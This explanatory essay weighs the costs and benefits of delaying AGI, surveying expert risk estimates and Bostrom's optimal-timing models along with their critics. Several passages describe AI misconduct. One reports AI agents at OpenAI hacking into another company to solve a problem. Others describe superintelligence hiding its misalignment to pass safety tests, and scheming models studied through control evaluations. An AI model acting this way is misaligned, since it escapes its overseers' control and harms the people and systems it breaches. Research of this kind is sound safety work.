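# The value of delaying AGI and what money can buy of it

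## What is being estimated

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost every intellectual task. Some people who expect such systems also fear them and want to delay them. A government considering a law to do so, or a donor considering a grant, needs to know how much one more year before AGI is worth and how much it would cost to get.

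*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) observed that researchers had put much effort into predicting when AGI would arrive, and apparently much less into asking which arrival date would be best. By 2026 the question had become practical. In July, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta asked the US government for tools to slow AI if the need arose, as Stan reported in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (2026). Daily Sabah's *AI leaders call to slow development amid fears for humanity's future* (2026) covered a September appeal by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, for AI firms to slow down. In a survey described in Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (2026), more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Calls to slow down need not specify how long the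 slowdown should last or what it would cost. For example, the statement in Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, a campaign led by online video creators, asks only for "a global slowdown through international agreements".

A delay is any shift of AGI's arrival or deployment to a later date, whatever the cause. The philosopher Nick Bostrom points out in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that chip export controls, taxes on data centres and laws that make it harder to lay off workers would probably all cause some delay, even where legislators pass them for other reasons. A pause, more narrowly, is a deliberate halt in developing or deploying more capable AI, for a set or open-ended period.

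Most advocates of delay hope to reduce existential risk, the probability that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. How bad either outcome would be depends on whose interests count. The person-affecting view counts only the interests of people who exist now or will exist regardless of what we do. The impersonal view also counts people whose existence depends on our choices, so extinction is a loss for every later generation as well as for the roughly eight billion people now alive.

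### The sum

Write *r* for the amount by which a delay lowers the probability of catastrophe, *V* for what a catastrophe would destroy, *B* for the benefits that arrive late because AGI does, and *a* for any probability of catastrophe that the delay itself adds. The net value of the delay is then

$$N = rV - B - aV.$$

The term *a* is easy to forget. A delay can add risk if work moves to less careful developers, or if it creates an overhang, meaning hardware or algorithms that accumulate while AI training is restrained and allow a sudden jump afterwards. It also leaves the world exposed for longer to wars, engineered pandemics and other disasters that advanced AI might have helped to prevent. *B* is also substantial. Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, because everyone now alive will eventually die and a successful AGI might postpone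 that by a very long time.

By Bostrom's figure, 170,000 people die every day, which is about 62 million a year, or 0.75 percent of the world's population. Suppose that a successful AGI would have saved all of them, and that delaying it by a year adds no risk of its own. On the person-affecting view, the delay then saves more lives than it loses only if it lowers the chance of AI killing everyone by more than roughly three quarters of a percentage point.

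That supposition is very optimistic about AGI's benefits. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expected rapid progress to result in about 1.1 million fewer deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050, far short of abolishing death. Smaller benefits would lower the bar, while using the 2.5 percent annual death rate from Bostrom's own timing models would raise it.

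On the impersonal view, *B* hardly matters. A year's delay takes very little from a future that might last for millions of years, whereas extinction takes all of it, so the value of delay depends almost entirely on whether *r* is larger than *a*. Bostrom argued in 2003 that, by this standard, even very long delays could in theory be worthwhile if they lowered existential risk. But the same reasoning counts just as strongly against a badly made pause that raises existential risk, even by a tenth of a percentage point.

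The price is a separate calculation. If a buyer spends *C* on an action that raises the probability of a delay of *T* years by *q*, then

$$\text{price per expected year} = \frac{C}{qT}.$$

Expected years of delay are the length of a delay multiplied by the probability that the action causes it, so a grant that adds a one-in-a-thousand chance of a two-year pause buys 0.002 expected years. A guaranteed one-year delay and a one-in-ten chance of a ten-year delay both count as one expected year, but their value can differ greatly. The guaranteed year is worth far more if the first year of extra safety work does most of the good, while the gamble is worth far more if the problem needs a decade. The price includes only what the buyer pays. A successful campaign might cost a donor very little per year of delay while the rest of the world bears *B*, so a low price is not evidence that the purchase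 is a good one.

### Why one year is not like another

The value of a year of delay depends on when it falls, but both formulas treat all years alike. Before AGI exists, safety researchers have to work on weaker precursors and hope that what they learn carries over. Between AGI's creation and its wide release, they can study the system itself, test it under controlled conditions and use its abilities to speed up their work. Bostrom therefore expects a burst of safety progress just after AGI becomes possible, followed by diminishing returns, and in his models the best policy is usually to reach that point quickly and then pause briefly. The burst is a reasonable assumption, but nobody can measure it in advance.

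A late year has drawbacks too. The dangerous system already exists, and by then near-AGI tools may have made biological weapons easier to build or raised the stakes between rival states enough to start a war. But if nothing alarming happens during an early pause, people may conclude that it was pointless and refuse to pause later, when it would have helped more. There may also be little early time left to buy. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* quotes Alexander Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, writing in November 2026 that "Superintelligence is arriving", and reports computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's warning that Congress has "maybe a year" left to act.

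Who imposes the delay matters just as much. A developer that is ahead of its competitors can pause and use its lead time, the interval before they catch up, for safety work. Bostrom finds this kind of pause relatively attractive because it needs no regulator or treaty and ends by itself when a competitor draws level. But he judges that it is unclear who is ahead now, and that the frontrunner's lead is only a few months. If the lead is three months, no amount of funding can make this kind of pause last a year.

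A national moratorium can last longer, but it can also outlast its purpose, particularly if it results from a mass movement against AI rather than a technical judgement about safety. If the law exempts national security, development may shift from civilian companies to the military, with less openness and more attention to destructive uses. A government could instead allow deployment once a system meets safety standards. This seems better in principle, but the standards have to be written precisely enough to apply.

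Milder restrictions are already a real possibility. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 50 percent chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On June 12, shortly after that survey closed, the US government ordered a halt to foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models that were already on the market. Such orders delay the use of a particular model but may have little effect on when somebody builds AGI.

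An international agreement keeps work that stops in one country from simply resuming in another. If it covers military programmes and inspectors can verify it, it also avoids the problem of the security exemption. But if development can't continue anywhere, a temporary ban could become permanent, and the apparatus that enforces it might become a danger. Without tight enforcement, the work continues in secret or in the states least willing to cooperate.

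Proposed pauses vary widely in length. Bostrom mentions a limited deal in which the United States and China suspend large training runs for a fixed period while inspectors check that the biggest data centres stand idle. Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible* sets out a much bigger proposal, in which states would stop the production of chips that can train new frontier models and allow only chips that run approved ones. The researchers think such a pause could hold for a decade or more. One expert in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thought that slowing the race could be harder than negotiating the nuclear arms treaties of the Cold War.

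So a single price per year of delay cannot cover all of these. Three months of a company's lead, which comes late and is fairly safe, differs from a small chance of a ten-year treaty in *r*, *a* and *B*, as well as in cost.

### How large the risk might be

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues something other than what the people responsible for it intended. This can happen without malice, when the system reaches a goal people set in a way nobody would have permitted. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) gives an example from the summer of 2026, when some 700 AI agents inside OpenAI hacked into another company to solve a problem. Such behaviour can do more harm as systems become more capable and people hand more decisions over to them. Safety researchers fear that a system well beyond human ability could break into almost any computer, build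 biological weapons or seize critical infrastructure, and that people would then be unable to regain control. Extra time helps if people use it to learn how to give such systems the right goals, or to build institutions that can keep them in check.

Estimates of the danger from well-known people in the field range from below 0.01 percent (Yann LeCun) to 99.9 percent (Roman Yampolskiy). *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), which collected these figures, notes that they do not all mean the same thing by "doom". In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10 percent. Others describe the risk in words rather than numbers. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes Paul Christiano as seeing "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon.

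Surveys narrow the range somewhat if one pays attention to their definitions. Between May 19 and June 10, 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe in which more than 10 percent of the people alive die within a five-year period. The median expert put the probability at 1 percent by 2030, 5 percent by 2050 and 10 percent by 2100 if AI progress up to 2030 is rapid, and at 0.08, 1 and 2 percent if it is slow. The panel's optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves less time for policy and society to adapt.

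It would be a mistake to use the gap of eight percentage points by 2100 as an estimate of the value of delay, because the two scenarios differ in far more than when AGI arrives. In 2030, AI in the slow scenario is still only a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The slow scenario also doesn't result from a pause, which would have side effects of its own.

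*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports numbers that sound much worse. Its 272 experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10 percent chance of turning catastrophic within five years. The mean estimate for dangerous capabilities was 21.5 percent. But the study's definition of catastrophe includes a million deaths or 100 billion dollars in losses, so it covers events that humanity would survive, such as a bad enough cyberattack.

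The usual source for the probability of extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power is still a 2023 survey of AI researchers, though AI capabilities have advanced a lot since then. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites the survey's median of 5 percent and its mean of 16.2 percent, which is higher because a minority gave very high answers. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey, three of the four versions of the question produced a median of 5 percent and the other produced 10 percent. The audience at the public event, at Harvard, gave a median of around 50 percent on an adapted version of the question. The wording had changed a little and two years had passed, but much of the difference surely comes from who chose to attend. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists selection and framing among the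 known weaknesses of expert surveys.

Experts also disagree in newer polls. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts how likely extinction or a comparable loss of control is before 2050. Three mathematics professors in Gothenburg said 60 to 80 percent, others called the evidence very weak, and still others thought too little is known to give a number.

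The level of risk enters the sum only through *r*, which is the risk multiplied by the safety-progress rate, the fraction by which a year of work lowers the remaining risk. If that rate is 10 percent, a figure chosen purely for illustration, someone who starts from the 5 percent median would expect a year's delay to lower the risk by half a percentage point, less than the three quarters of a point needed to offset a year's deaths. Someone who starts from Hubinger's 10 percent would expect a full point, which is enough. Someone who thinks doom is nearly certain and expects nothing from further research would expect the delay to bring an extra year of life but no gain in safety.

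## Models of how long to wait

Delaying AGI gives more time for safety work but prolongs exposure to other dangers. Several writers have derived formulas for the best date from this trade-off. They agree that waiting is worthwhile as long as the extra safety outweighs the extra exposure, but their dates can differ by a decade or more, mainly because they count different things as exposure.

### One large risk against many small ones

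In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, Stephen McAleese distinguishes state risks from step risks. A state risk, such as nuclear war or a large asteroid strike, accumulates for as long as the world stays vulnerable to it. A step risk comes all at once, during or just after a dangerous event such as the creation of the first superintelligence. Delaying superintelligence reduces the step risk but lets state risks accumulate for longer, since an aligned superintelligence could remove most of them.

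McAleese presents his numbers as guesses. He thought that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had about a 50 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe. That is between the 90 percent or more he would expect if nobody had worked on alignment and the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of 10 percent for this century, which assumes a serious effort. He then assumes that each year of research lowers the risk by one percentage point, so the problem takes about 50 years to solve. He makes the decline linear because he expects opposing effects to roughly cancel. Progress slows because researchers solve the easiest problems first, but it speeds up as their number grows and the systems they study become more like the eventual superintelligence.

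By McAleese's rule, humanity should delay superintelligence if each year without it adds less than about one percentage point of other existential risk, and hurry if it adds more. Natural disasters add far less than that. Ord puts all natural existential risks together at about 1 in 10,000 per century, or 0.0001 percent a year. Human-made dangers such as engineered pathogens matter more, but even if they made the total a thousand times larger, a year's delay would add only about 0.1 percentage points of other risk while removing one point of AI risk.

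This rule slightly undervalues delay, because another catastrophe deprives humanity of its future only if AI would otherwise have gone well. If a year of waiting lowers AI risk from 50 to 49 percent, the chance of success rises from 50 to 51 percent, a proportional gain of 2 percent. Waiting is therefore worthwhile if the chance of some other existential catastrophe that year is below about 2 percent, rather than the 1 percent the rule implies.

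Bostrom cites Binder's *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021) for a minimal formal version. Let *h* be the background hazard, here the yearly probability of extinction from other causes, and let *p*(*t*) be the probability that deployment at time *t* ends in catastrophe. Humanity comes through both with probability

$$S(t) = e^{-ht}\,(1 - p(t)).$$

Waiting raises *S* as long as the chance of a successful deployment, 1 − *p*, grows by a larger percentage each year than *h*. The best moment comes when the two rates are equal. If safety work removes a constant share of the remaining risk, so that *p* shrinks at a continuous rate *r*, this becomes a simple threshold. Deployment is best once the risk has fallen to

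$$p^* = \frac{h}{h + r}.$$

Suppose that safety work cuts the risk from AGI by 10 percent a year and the background hazard is 0.1 percent a year. If the risk is 10 percent, another year of work lowers it to 9 percent. The chance of success rises from 90 to 91 percent, a relative gain of 1.1 percent, which is eleven times the hazard. If the risk is 1 percent, another year raises the chance of success by only 0.1 percent, and the hazard roughly cancels the gain. Below a risk of about 0.9 percent, waiting does more harm than good.

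A constant hazard eventually kills everyone, so in this model taking some risk on deployment is always better than waiting forever. More worryingly, a government that cares mainly about its own survival and sees a 1 percent chance each year of its own destruction has a risk threshold of 8.7 percent, more than nine times the threshold that is best for humanity. A safety technique that lowers the risk from 12 to 8 percent may therefore lead that government to launch a system it would otherwise have held back.

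### From extinction to ordinary death

Bostrom's February 2026 working paper keeps this structure but takes the person-affecting view. Most earlier work, including his "Astronomical Waste" and several economists' growth models, took the impersonal view. The background hazard in the new paper is therefore an individual's chance of dying, which in any year is far higher than humanity's chance of extinction.

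He begins with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without it, he gives the average person 40 more years, because life expectancy at birth is about 73 worldwide and the median age is a little over 30. With it, he supposes that medicine could hold everyone's mortality at the level of healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries. They die at a rate of roughly 0.05 to 0.08 percent a year, and at that rate a person would live for about 1,400 more years on average. If an immediate launch kills everyone with probability *x*, it raises life expectancy when

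$$(1 - x)\cdot 1400 > 40,$$

which holds for any *x* below about 97 percent.

This result concerns average lifespan and compares the two most extreme options, building superintelligence now and never building it. Nobody has to choose between those two. The threshold also depends heavily on how many years of life superintelligence would add. If it added only 20 years to the average life, Bostrom's threshold would drop to 33 percent.

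### The best date

For the timing question, let *t* be the number of years until launch, *m*₀ the yearly hazard of death before AGI and *m*₁ the hazard after a successful launch. With 40 and 1,400 years of remaining life, *m*₀ is 1/40, or 2.5 percent, and *m*₁ is 1/1400, or about 0.07 percent. Let *p*₀ be the probability that a launch today would kill everyone and *g* the safety-progress rate. The continuous rate is *r* = −ln(1 − *g*), so the risk at time *t* is *p*₀e^(−*rt*). (This *r* is a speed, unlike the *r* in the net value of a delay, which was the total fall in risk.) The expected remaining years of life for a person alive today are

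$$E(t) = \frac{1 - e^{-m_0 t}}{m_0} + e^{-m_0 t}\left(1 - p_0 e^{-rt}\right)\frac{1}{m_1}.$$

The first term counts the years people live while they wait. In the second term, e^(−*m*₀*t*) is the chance of surviving the wait, the bracket is the chance that the launch succeeds, and 1/*m*₁ is the 1,400 years that follow. *E*(*t*) is greatest at

$$t^* = \frac{1}{r}\ln\!\left[\frac{p_0\,(m_0 + r)}{m_0 - m_1}\right],$$

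or at zero, meaning an immediate launch, if the expression in square brackets is 1 or less. Put differently, launch is best as soon as the risk has fallen to (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*). Apart from the small *m*₁, this is the threshold *h*/(*h* + *r*) again, with ordinary death in place of extinction.

With an initial risk of 50 percent and a safety-progress rate of 20 percent a year (*r* ≈ 0.223), the best wait is about 7.3 years. By then the risk has fallen to 9.8 percent, and one in six of the people alive at the start has died. Even so, average life expectancy, counted from the start, is about 1,059 years, compared with 700 for an immediate launch.

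Most of the gain from waiting comes early. In the first year the risk falls from 50 to 40 percent, which adds a tenth of 1,400 years, or 140 years per person. Deaths during the year subtract about 21 years per person, and living through the year adds about one, so the net gain is about 120 life-years per person. The second year adds 87, and the seventh only about 6.

With an initial risk of 10 percent and the same rate of progress, the best wait is only about five weeks. Waiting a full year would cut the risk to 8 percent, which would add 28 expected years of life per person, but deaths during the wait would subtract about 32. Counting the year people live in the meantime, the net loss is about 3 years. That is tiny compared with an expectation of 1,260 years, so the choice of date hardly matters, even though the formula gives a precise one. A five-year wait would reduce the expectation by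 about 60 years, or 5 percent, and cut the risk of extinction from 10 percent to 3.3 percent.

In the model, the best wait is longest when safety research is slow but still fast enough to make waiting worthwhile. If it is any slower, the best course is to launch at once. At 50 percent risk and 1 percent progress a year, the first year of waiting lowers the risk by half a percentage point, which gains 7 life-years per person, while deaths during that year lose 17. The best wait is 9.4 years with progress of 10 percent a year, 3.9 years with 50 percent and 1.7 years with 90 percent, because faster research finishes sooner. This reasoning requires knowing the rate in advance, and a slow year may just mean that the breakthrough has yet to come.

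Some readers of the paper found the figure of 1,400 years arbitrary. Raising it barely changes the best wait, because a longer expected life after AGI makes it worse to die before the launch and also worse to die in it. If a successful launch made people immortal, the best wait starting from a 50 percent risk would shrink only from 7.3 years to 7.2. A much lower figure has a larger effect. If people could expect 60 more years after AGI instead of 1,400, the best wait would be 12.1 years starting from a 50 percent risk and 4.9 years starting from 10 percent.

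### How people value long lives

Bostrom then relaxes the assumption that every year of life counts equally. Each row in this table keeps the assumptions of the row above and adds one. Each column combines an initial risk with a yearly rate of safety progress.

| Assumptions | 50% risk, 1% progress | 20% risk, 10% progress | 50% risk, 10% progress | 50% risk, 50% progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life-years only | launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
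| 3% discount rate | 29.1 years | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 3.9 years |
| Life twice as good after AGI | launch now | launch now | 6.7 years | 3.2 years |
| Risk aversion | 4.4 years | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 3.6 years |

Discounting means caring less about a year of life because it lies further in the future. At 3 percent a year, the 1,400 years after a successful launch are worth only about 33 years today, while the 40 years without AGI are worth about 18. Discounting shrinks the potential gain much more than it shrinks what would be lost, so it favors more caution. The highest risk of failure at which launching now is better than never launching falls from 97 percent to 44 percent. The 97 percent figure assumes that a year of life in the year 3000 matters as much as one next year.

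A better life after AGI favors an earlier launch, but only up to a point. With the 3 percent discount rate and safety progress of 10 percent a year, even an infinitely good future would not justify an immediate launch at a risk above 34 percent, because waiting improves the odds of reaching it. If the improvement in life is large enough, a higher discount rate makes the best launch date earlier instead of later, because impatient people want the better life sooner.

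The last row accounts for risk aversion, since few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately. Bostrom uses a standard utility function in which each additional year is worth a little less than the one before, with a curvature taken from studies in health economics. The waits become longer again, but the risk at launch stays high. With 50 percent initial risk and 10 percent progress, the launch would still carry a 20.6 percent chance of killing everyone.

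These are averages over the world's population, and people's interests differ. The old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so an early launch suits them better than it suits people who are young and comfortable. A policy that gives extra weight to the worst off therefore shortens the wait. Someone who thinks life beyond about 70 adds little would want a much longer wait, since a failed launch could deprive the young of a normal lifespan. Bostrom rejects that view, arguing that people value old age less because of illness and loneliness, which a successful AGI could relieve.

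### Why hurry first and pause later

In the models so far, safety progress is steady. In the next set it comes in phases, including the burst Bostrom expects once researchers have a real AGI to study. Before AGI, safety work removes 5 or 10 percent of the remaining risk a year. Once AGI is available, the yearly rate is 70 percent for the first 3.6 months, 25 percent for the next year, 5 or 10 percent for the five years after that, and 2 percent from then on.

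At these rates, the first 3.6 months remove 30 percent of the risk, as much as seven years of work at 5 percent a year, and the first 1.3 years remove nearly half. If AGI is five years away and progress until then is 5 percent a year, the best pause after its arrival is 3.6 months for someone who puts today's risk at 5 percent, about 9 months at 20 percent, 1.3 years at 50 percent and five years at 95 percent. Pauses of exactly 3.6 months and 1.3 years recur throughout Bostrom's results because he assumed that progress would slow at those points, so these lengths reflect his assumptions as much as the model's calculations.

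Bostrom also lets the decision-maker shorten the period before AGI. In the same scenario, the best plan at 20 or 50 percent risk is to reach AGI immediately instead of in five years and then pause for 1.3 years, so the launch comes 3.7 years earlier than it otherwise would. At 80 percent risk, it is better not to speed up. He draws his motto, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", from results like these.

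The motto depends on a burst of safety progress once AGI exists, and on the developer being able to pause at that point. If a year of safety work achieved as much before AGI as after it, only the launch date would matter, and there would be no reason to hurry towards the capability. A developer with a lead of a few months might hurry to AGI and then find that it can't pause for the full 1.3 years. It would then have lost several years of ordinary safety progress and gained only part of the burst. Bostrom thinks that the date of AGI's arrival may be hard to shift much, and that the pause afterwards is more open to deliberate choice.

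The best plan also changes if researchers can learn how dangerous the system is. In the last model, they don't know the AGI's risk of causing a catastrophe when it arrives. The risk is equally likely to be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 percent. They run a test each time their work has cut the risk by another fifth, and the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. A single test at the outset would move the estimated risk from 50 percent, the average of the seven values, to about 20 percent after a pass or 80 percent after a fail.

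With testing, the best plan is a rule for responding to evidence rather than a fixed date. Bostrom finds that when AGI is five years away and early progress is 5 percent a year, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 20.2 to 17.3 percent. In another scenario, testing shortens the average pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years and slightly raises the risk, because developers no longer hold back systems that keep passing. Testing improves expected utility in all eight of his scenarios, by 0.06 to 3.6 percent.

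Those gains assume that test results reflect a system's true risk. Haggstrom warns in *Full speed ahead!* that a misaligned superintelligence may hide its misalignment or its full abilities. Such a system would pass the tests far more often than its risk warrants, so developers would launch early in the cases where they most needed to wait.

### Which death rate?

The waits depend strongly on *m*₀, and its value of 2.5 percent a year is much too high for the near future. The actual death rate is about 0.75 percent, so the models imply about 200 million deaths a year, more than three times as many as really occur.

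The mismatch comes from treating the risk of death as constant. Forty years is a fair estimate of average remaining life, but most people die old, and the world's population is fairly young. A constant annual risk of 1/40 gives the right average but places many deaths in the next few years that would really happen decades later. Those next few years are the ones that matter when choosing between launching now and launching a little later.

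If the formula uses an annual death rate of 0.75 percent, with 10 percent initial risk and 20 percent progress, the best wait rises from five weeks to about 5.5 years, and a full year's delay gains about 19 life-years per person instead of losing about 3. But a constant 0.75 percent is also wrong, since it implies that people would live 133 more years on average without AGI. A better approximation starts at 0.75 percent and increases the rate by about 3.8 percent a year as today's population ages, which brings the average back to 40 years. The best wait is then about 4.7 years.

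Safety progress is 20 percent a year in every row of the table below. The last row returns to the impersonal view, with an illustrative 0.1 percent yearly chance of extinction from causes other than AI.

| Yearly background hazard | Launch when risk falls to | Wait from 10% risk | Wait from 50% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5%, constant | 9.8% | 5 weeks | 7.3 years |
| 0.75%, rising as people age | 3.5% to 4.5% | 4.7 years | 10.8 years |
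| 0.75%, constant | 2.9% | 5.5 years | 12.7 years |
| 0.1%, extinction only | 0.4% | 14 years | 21 years |

So for someone who starts from a moderate risk, correcting the death rate moves the person-affecting answer a good part of the way towards the impersonal one. The correction matters less in the richer models, where much of the reason to launch early is impatience rather than mortality. With a 3 percent discount rate and life twice as good after AGI, changing the constant hazard from 2.5 to 0.75 percent shifts the answer in the 10 percent case only from launching immediately to waiting about nine months.

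Bostrom does not compare his own figure for daily deaths with the hazard in his models, and his critics have mostly attacked other assumptions. The closest he comes is a test that changes mortality only after AGI becomes available. If mortality then falls to 1/1400 a year, the best pause at 50 percent risk grows from 1.3 to 6.3 years, assuming AGI is five years away and early progress is 5 percent. At 20 percent risk, it grows only from about 9 months to 1.3 years. Doubling mortality does not change the best pause at 50 percent risk.

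Other catastrophes could push the hazard back up. In the online discussion of his paper, Bostrom pointed to a large nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or a general breakdown of order, any of which would be devastating for people alive today even if humanity later recovered. On the person-affecting view, such a disaster counts in proportion to the people it kills, so a 1 percent yearly chance of losing a tenth of humanity would raise the hazard from 0.75 to 0.85 percent. The world would have to be much more dangerous than that for the hazard to return to the original 2.5 percent, though near-AGI systems in the wrong hands might make it so.

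### Objections to the person-affecting models

Much of the criticism concerns who and what the models count. Haggstrom objects that they consider only people alive today, and mainly their well-being, although many people also care about future generations. If most people were asked what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000, he thinks they would find the question absurd rather than answer 95 percent, or even 1 percent. It also troubles him that the paper never mentions consent. He would want at least a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone builds superintelligence. He calls the paper's claim to adopt only one perspective a "deniability clause" that lets the author disown reckless conclusions while policymakers take them literally.

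In the basic model, launching immediately at a 95 percent risk is best only if safety research makes no progress. With progress of just 0.1 percent a year, the best wait is about 17 years. But the complaint about consent stands whatever the numbers are. Bostrom answered similar criticism in the online discussion by saying that he doesn't hold the person-affecting view all things considered. He regards it as one part of a more plausible mixed view, and therefore worth working out separately. He added that a patient makes the final decision about surgery and can still use an analysis of the odds. That is a fair defence of the calculation, but it doesn't settle how billions of people who disagree should make a single decision about AGI.

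In the same discussion, Jan Kulveit listed things that ordinary people want but the models leave out: happy lives for their children, the world not ending, and perhaps a world they can understand. Bostrom replied that concern for one's children favours a later launch and concern for one's parents favours an earlier one, so the two may roughly cancel. He thought that AI could make the world easier to understand. He conceded that the wish for the world not to end belongs to an impersonal analysis that he has not carried out. That wish is the most important item on the list because it could change the dates most.

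One reader of Bostrom's paper rebuilt the basic model, reproduced its main table apart from one misprint, and then supposed that people would give up 10 percent of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With 20 percent initial risk and 10 percent progress, the wait grew from 8 months to 11 years, expected lifespan fell from 1,120 to 1,008 years, and the risk at launch fell from nearly 19 percent to about 6. The table no longer had any immediate launches, and every wait grew by at least four years. The 10 percent is arbitrary, and nobody knows how much people would really give up. A defender of the paper cited survey work by Schubert and colleagues in which participants, when asked in the plainest way, did not find human extinction uniquely bad. Still, the sacrifice seems modest, since people would have about a thousand years to live.

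Another objection starts from a footnote in which Bostrom says that the risk can also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies at launch. On that reading, a launch that is certain to kill 97 percent of people and give the other 3 percent 1,400 years of life scores the same as one with a 97 percent chance of killing everyone. Most people would find the certain version monstrous. Yet anyone who cares at all about future generations should prefer it to the gamble, because it leaves survivors. The objector concludes that the gamble must be even worse.

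Bostrom answers that 97 percent is only the level of risk up to which a launch raises life expectancy under the stated assumptions, and that he never meant it as an acceptable risk. He adds that people may see a moral difference between killing part of the population and letting a technology develop, even if the numbers match, and that the version in which the deaths are certain creates extreme inequality between survivors and victims. The objector replies that the later models have the same problem at lower risks. For example, with 50 percent initial risk and 5 percent progress, the best launch in the basic model still carries a 32 percent risk. The comparison doesn't refute the arithmetic, but it shows that a gain in average lifespan settles little about whether a risk is permissible.

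The models also allow only two results, a long life or death. The summary *nick bostrom optimal timing for superintelligence* identifies two main weaknesses: the models ignore fates worse than extinction, such as permanent rule by one's political enemies, and they ignore how much people care about the survival of the species. The best launch date is later if some failures are worse than death, and earlier if some misaligned systems would spare people. Bostrom considers it far from certain that a misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone.

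Several readers asked why AGI should be the only way to a long life. The paper examines what would happen if medicine cut mortality without AGI, but gives no probability of this happening in the next few decades. Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine, or in preserving the brains of the dead for later revival, would justify a slower pace, but noted that anti-aging research has progressed slowly and hardly anybody signs up for brain preservation. If such treatments looked likely within 20 years, the young could wait for a much safer AGI, but many of the old would not live long enough.

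Finally, one reader worried that anyone who keeps rerunning the model will never launch. Suppose the best wait is three years. A year later, the people then alive again have 40 years left on average, so the best wait might still be three years, and the same could happen every year. This doesn't happen in the basic model, because the risk falls during the wait. Each year of steady progress shortens the remaining wait by exactly one year, so a 7.3-year wait becomes 6.3 years.

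The worry is justified for the version with risk aversion, because the first bit of extra life before a possible death is worth a great deal. With an initial risk of 50 percent and safety progress of only 0.1 percent a year, the optimal wait in Bostrom's results is 1.9 years, which lowers the risk to 49.9 percent. But someone who recalculates on launch day no longer counts the 1.9 years already lived and faces almost the same risk, so the optimal wait is again about 1.9 years. The problem is milder with 10 percent progress a year. The optimal wait is then 8.4 years, which lowers the risk to about 21 percent, and a new calculation starting at 20 percent gives a further wait of 1.1 years.

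People may also put off the launch for reasons of their own. They may resolve to launch and then keep delaying, like Bostrom's swimmer who has decided to enter cold water but keeps thinking "not today". Or the people in charge may be healthy enough to prefer a later date, and be replaced before it arrives by a new group with the same preference. Bostrom expects competition between developers to prevent endless postponement in most cases, but is less confident where one dominant developer or an international body controls the date.

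## What an extra year adds to alignment

Every estimate of the best launch date depends on an assumed rate of safety progress. Nobody has measured that rate, so Bostrom tried values from 0.1 to 90 percent a year. The evidence for any particular value is a few guesses by people who work on the problem and, since autumn 2026, some awkward findings about current models.

Extra time gives alignment research more researcher-years, better systems to study and more help from AI itself.

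### How time turns into safety

A delay adds a year just before AGI, when there will probably be more safety researchers than there are today. Suppose AGI is five years away and the number of researchers grows by 20 percent a year, a rate chosen for illustration. Over those five years, they would do as much work as today's researchers would do in 7.4 years. A one-year delay would add another 2.5 years' worth, increasing the total by a third. If the field stayed the same size, the extra year would add only a fifth.

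Researchers can answer some questions only by examining a system that resembles the dangerous one, so more working hours alone are not enough. The hardest of these questions concern scheming, in which an AI hides its real aims until it can act on them. A scheming AI behaves well in tests because it is being tested. *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap*, a summary of a plan for a safety-minded AI company, describes several ways to study scheming despite this. Researchers can train a model to scheme on purpose and see which remedies work, or they can try to catch a model that has started scheming on its own. They can also run control evaluations, which check whether the safeguards around a model would hold even if it tried to do harm. Training a model to scheme is the easiest method, but such a model may differ so much from a real schemer that the same remedies don't work on both.

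AI labour could matter more than either of these. If a year of ordinary work removes a fraction *g* of the remaining risk, and AI makes the whole research effort *k* times as productive, then a year removes

$$1 - (1 - g)^k.$$

If the annual reduction is 10 percent, tripling productivity raises it to 27 percent, and a tenfold increase raises it to 65 percent. But people still have to understand and check the results. According to the roadmap, this will eventually become the bottleneck, and a cleverer AI would then produce no more usable research because its supervisors would have to hold it back until they caught up.

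The roadmap's plan follows from these last two advantages, AI labour and better systems to study. It assumes a responsible company that leads its competitors by one to twelve months. The company makes its models more capable until they could, in principle, take over AI research and safety research from humans. Then it stops and uses most of its lead to make those models trustworthy before handing the work over to them. It keeps a little of the lead so that the models can proceed carefully. Bostrom expects a burst of safety progress at that stage for the same two reasons.

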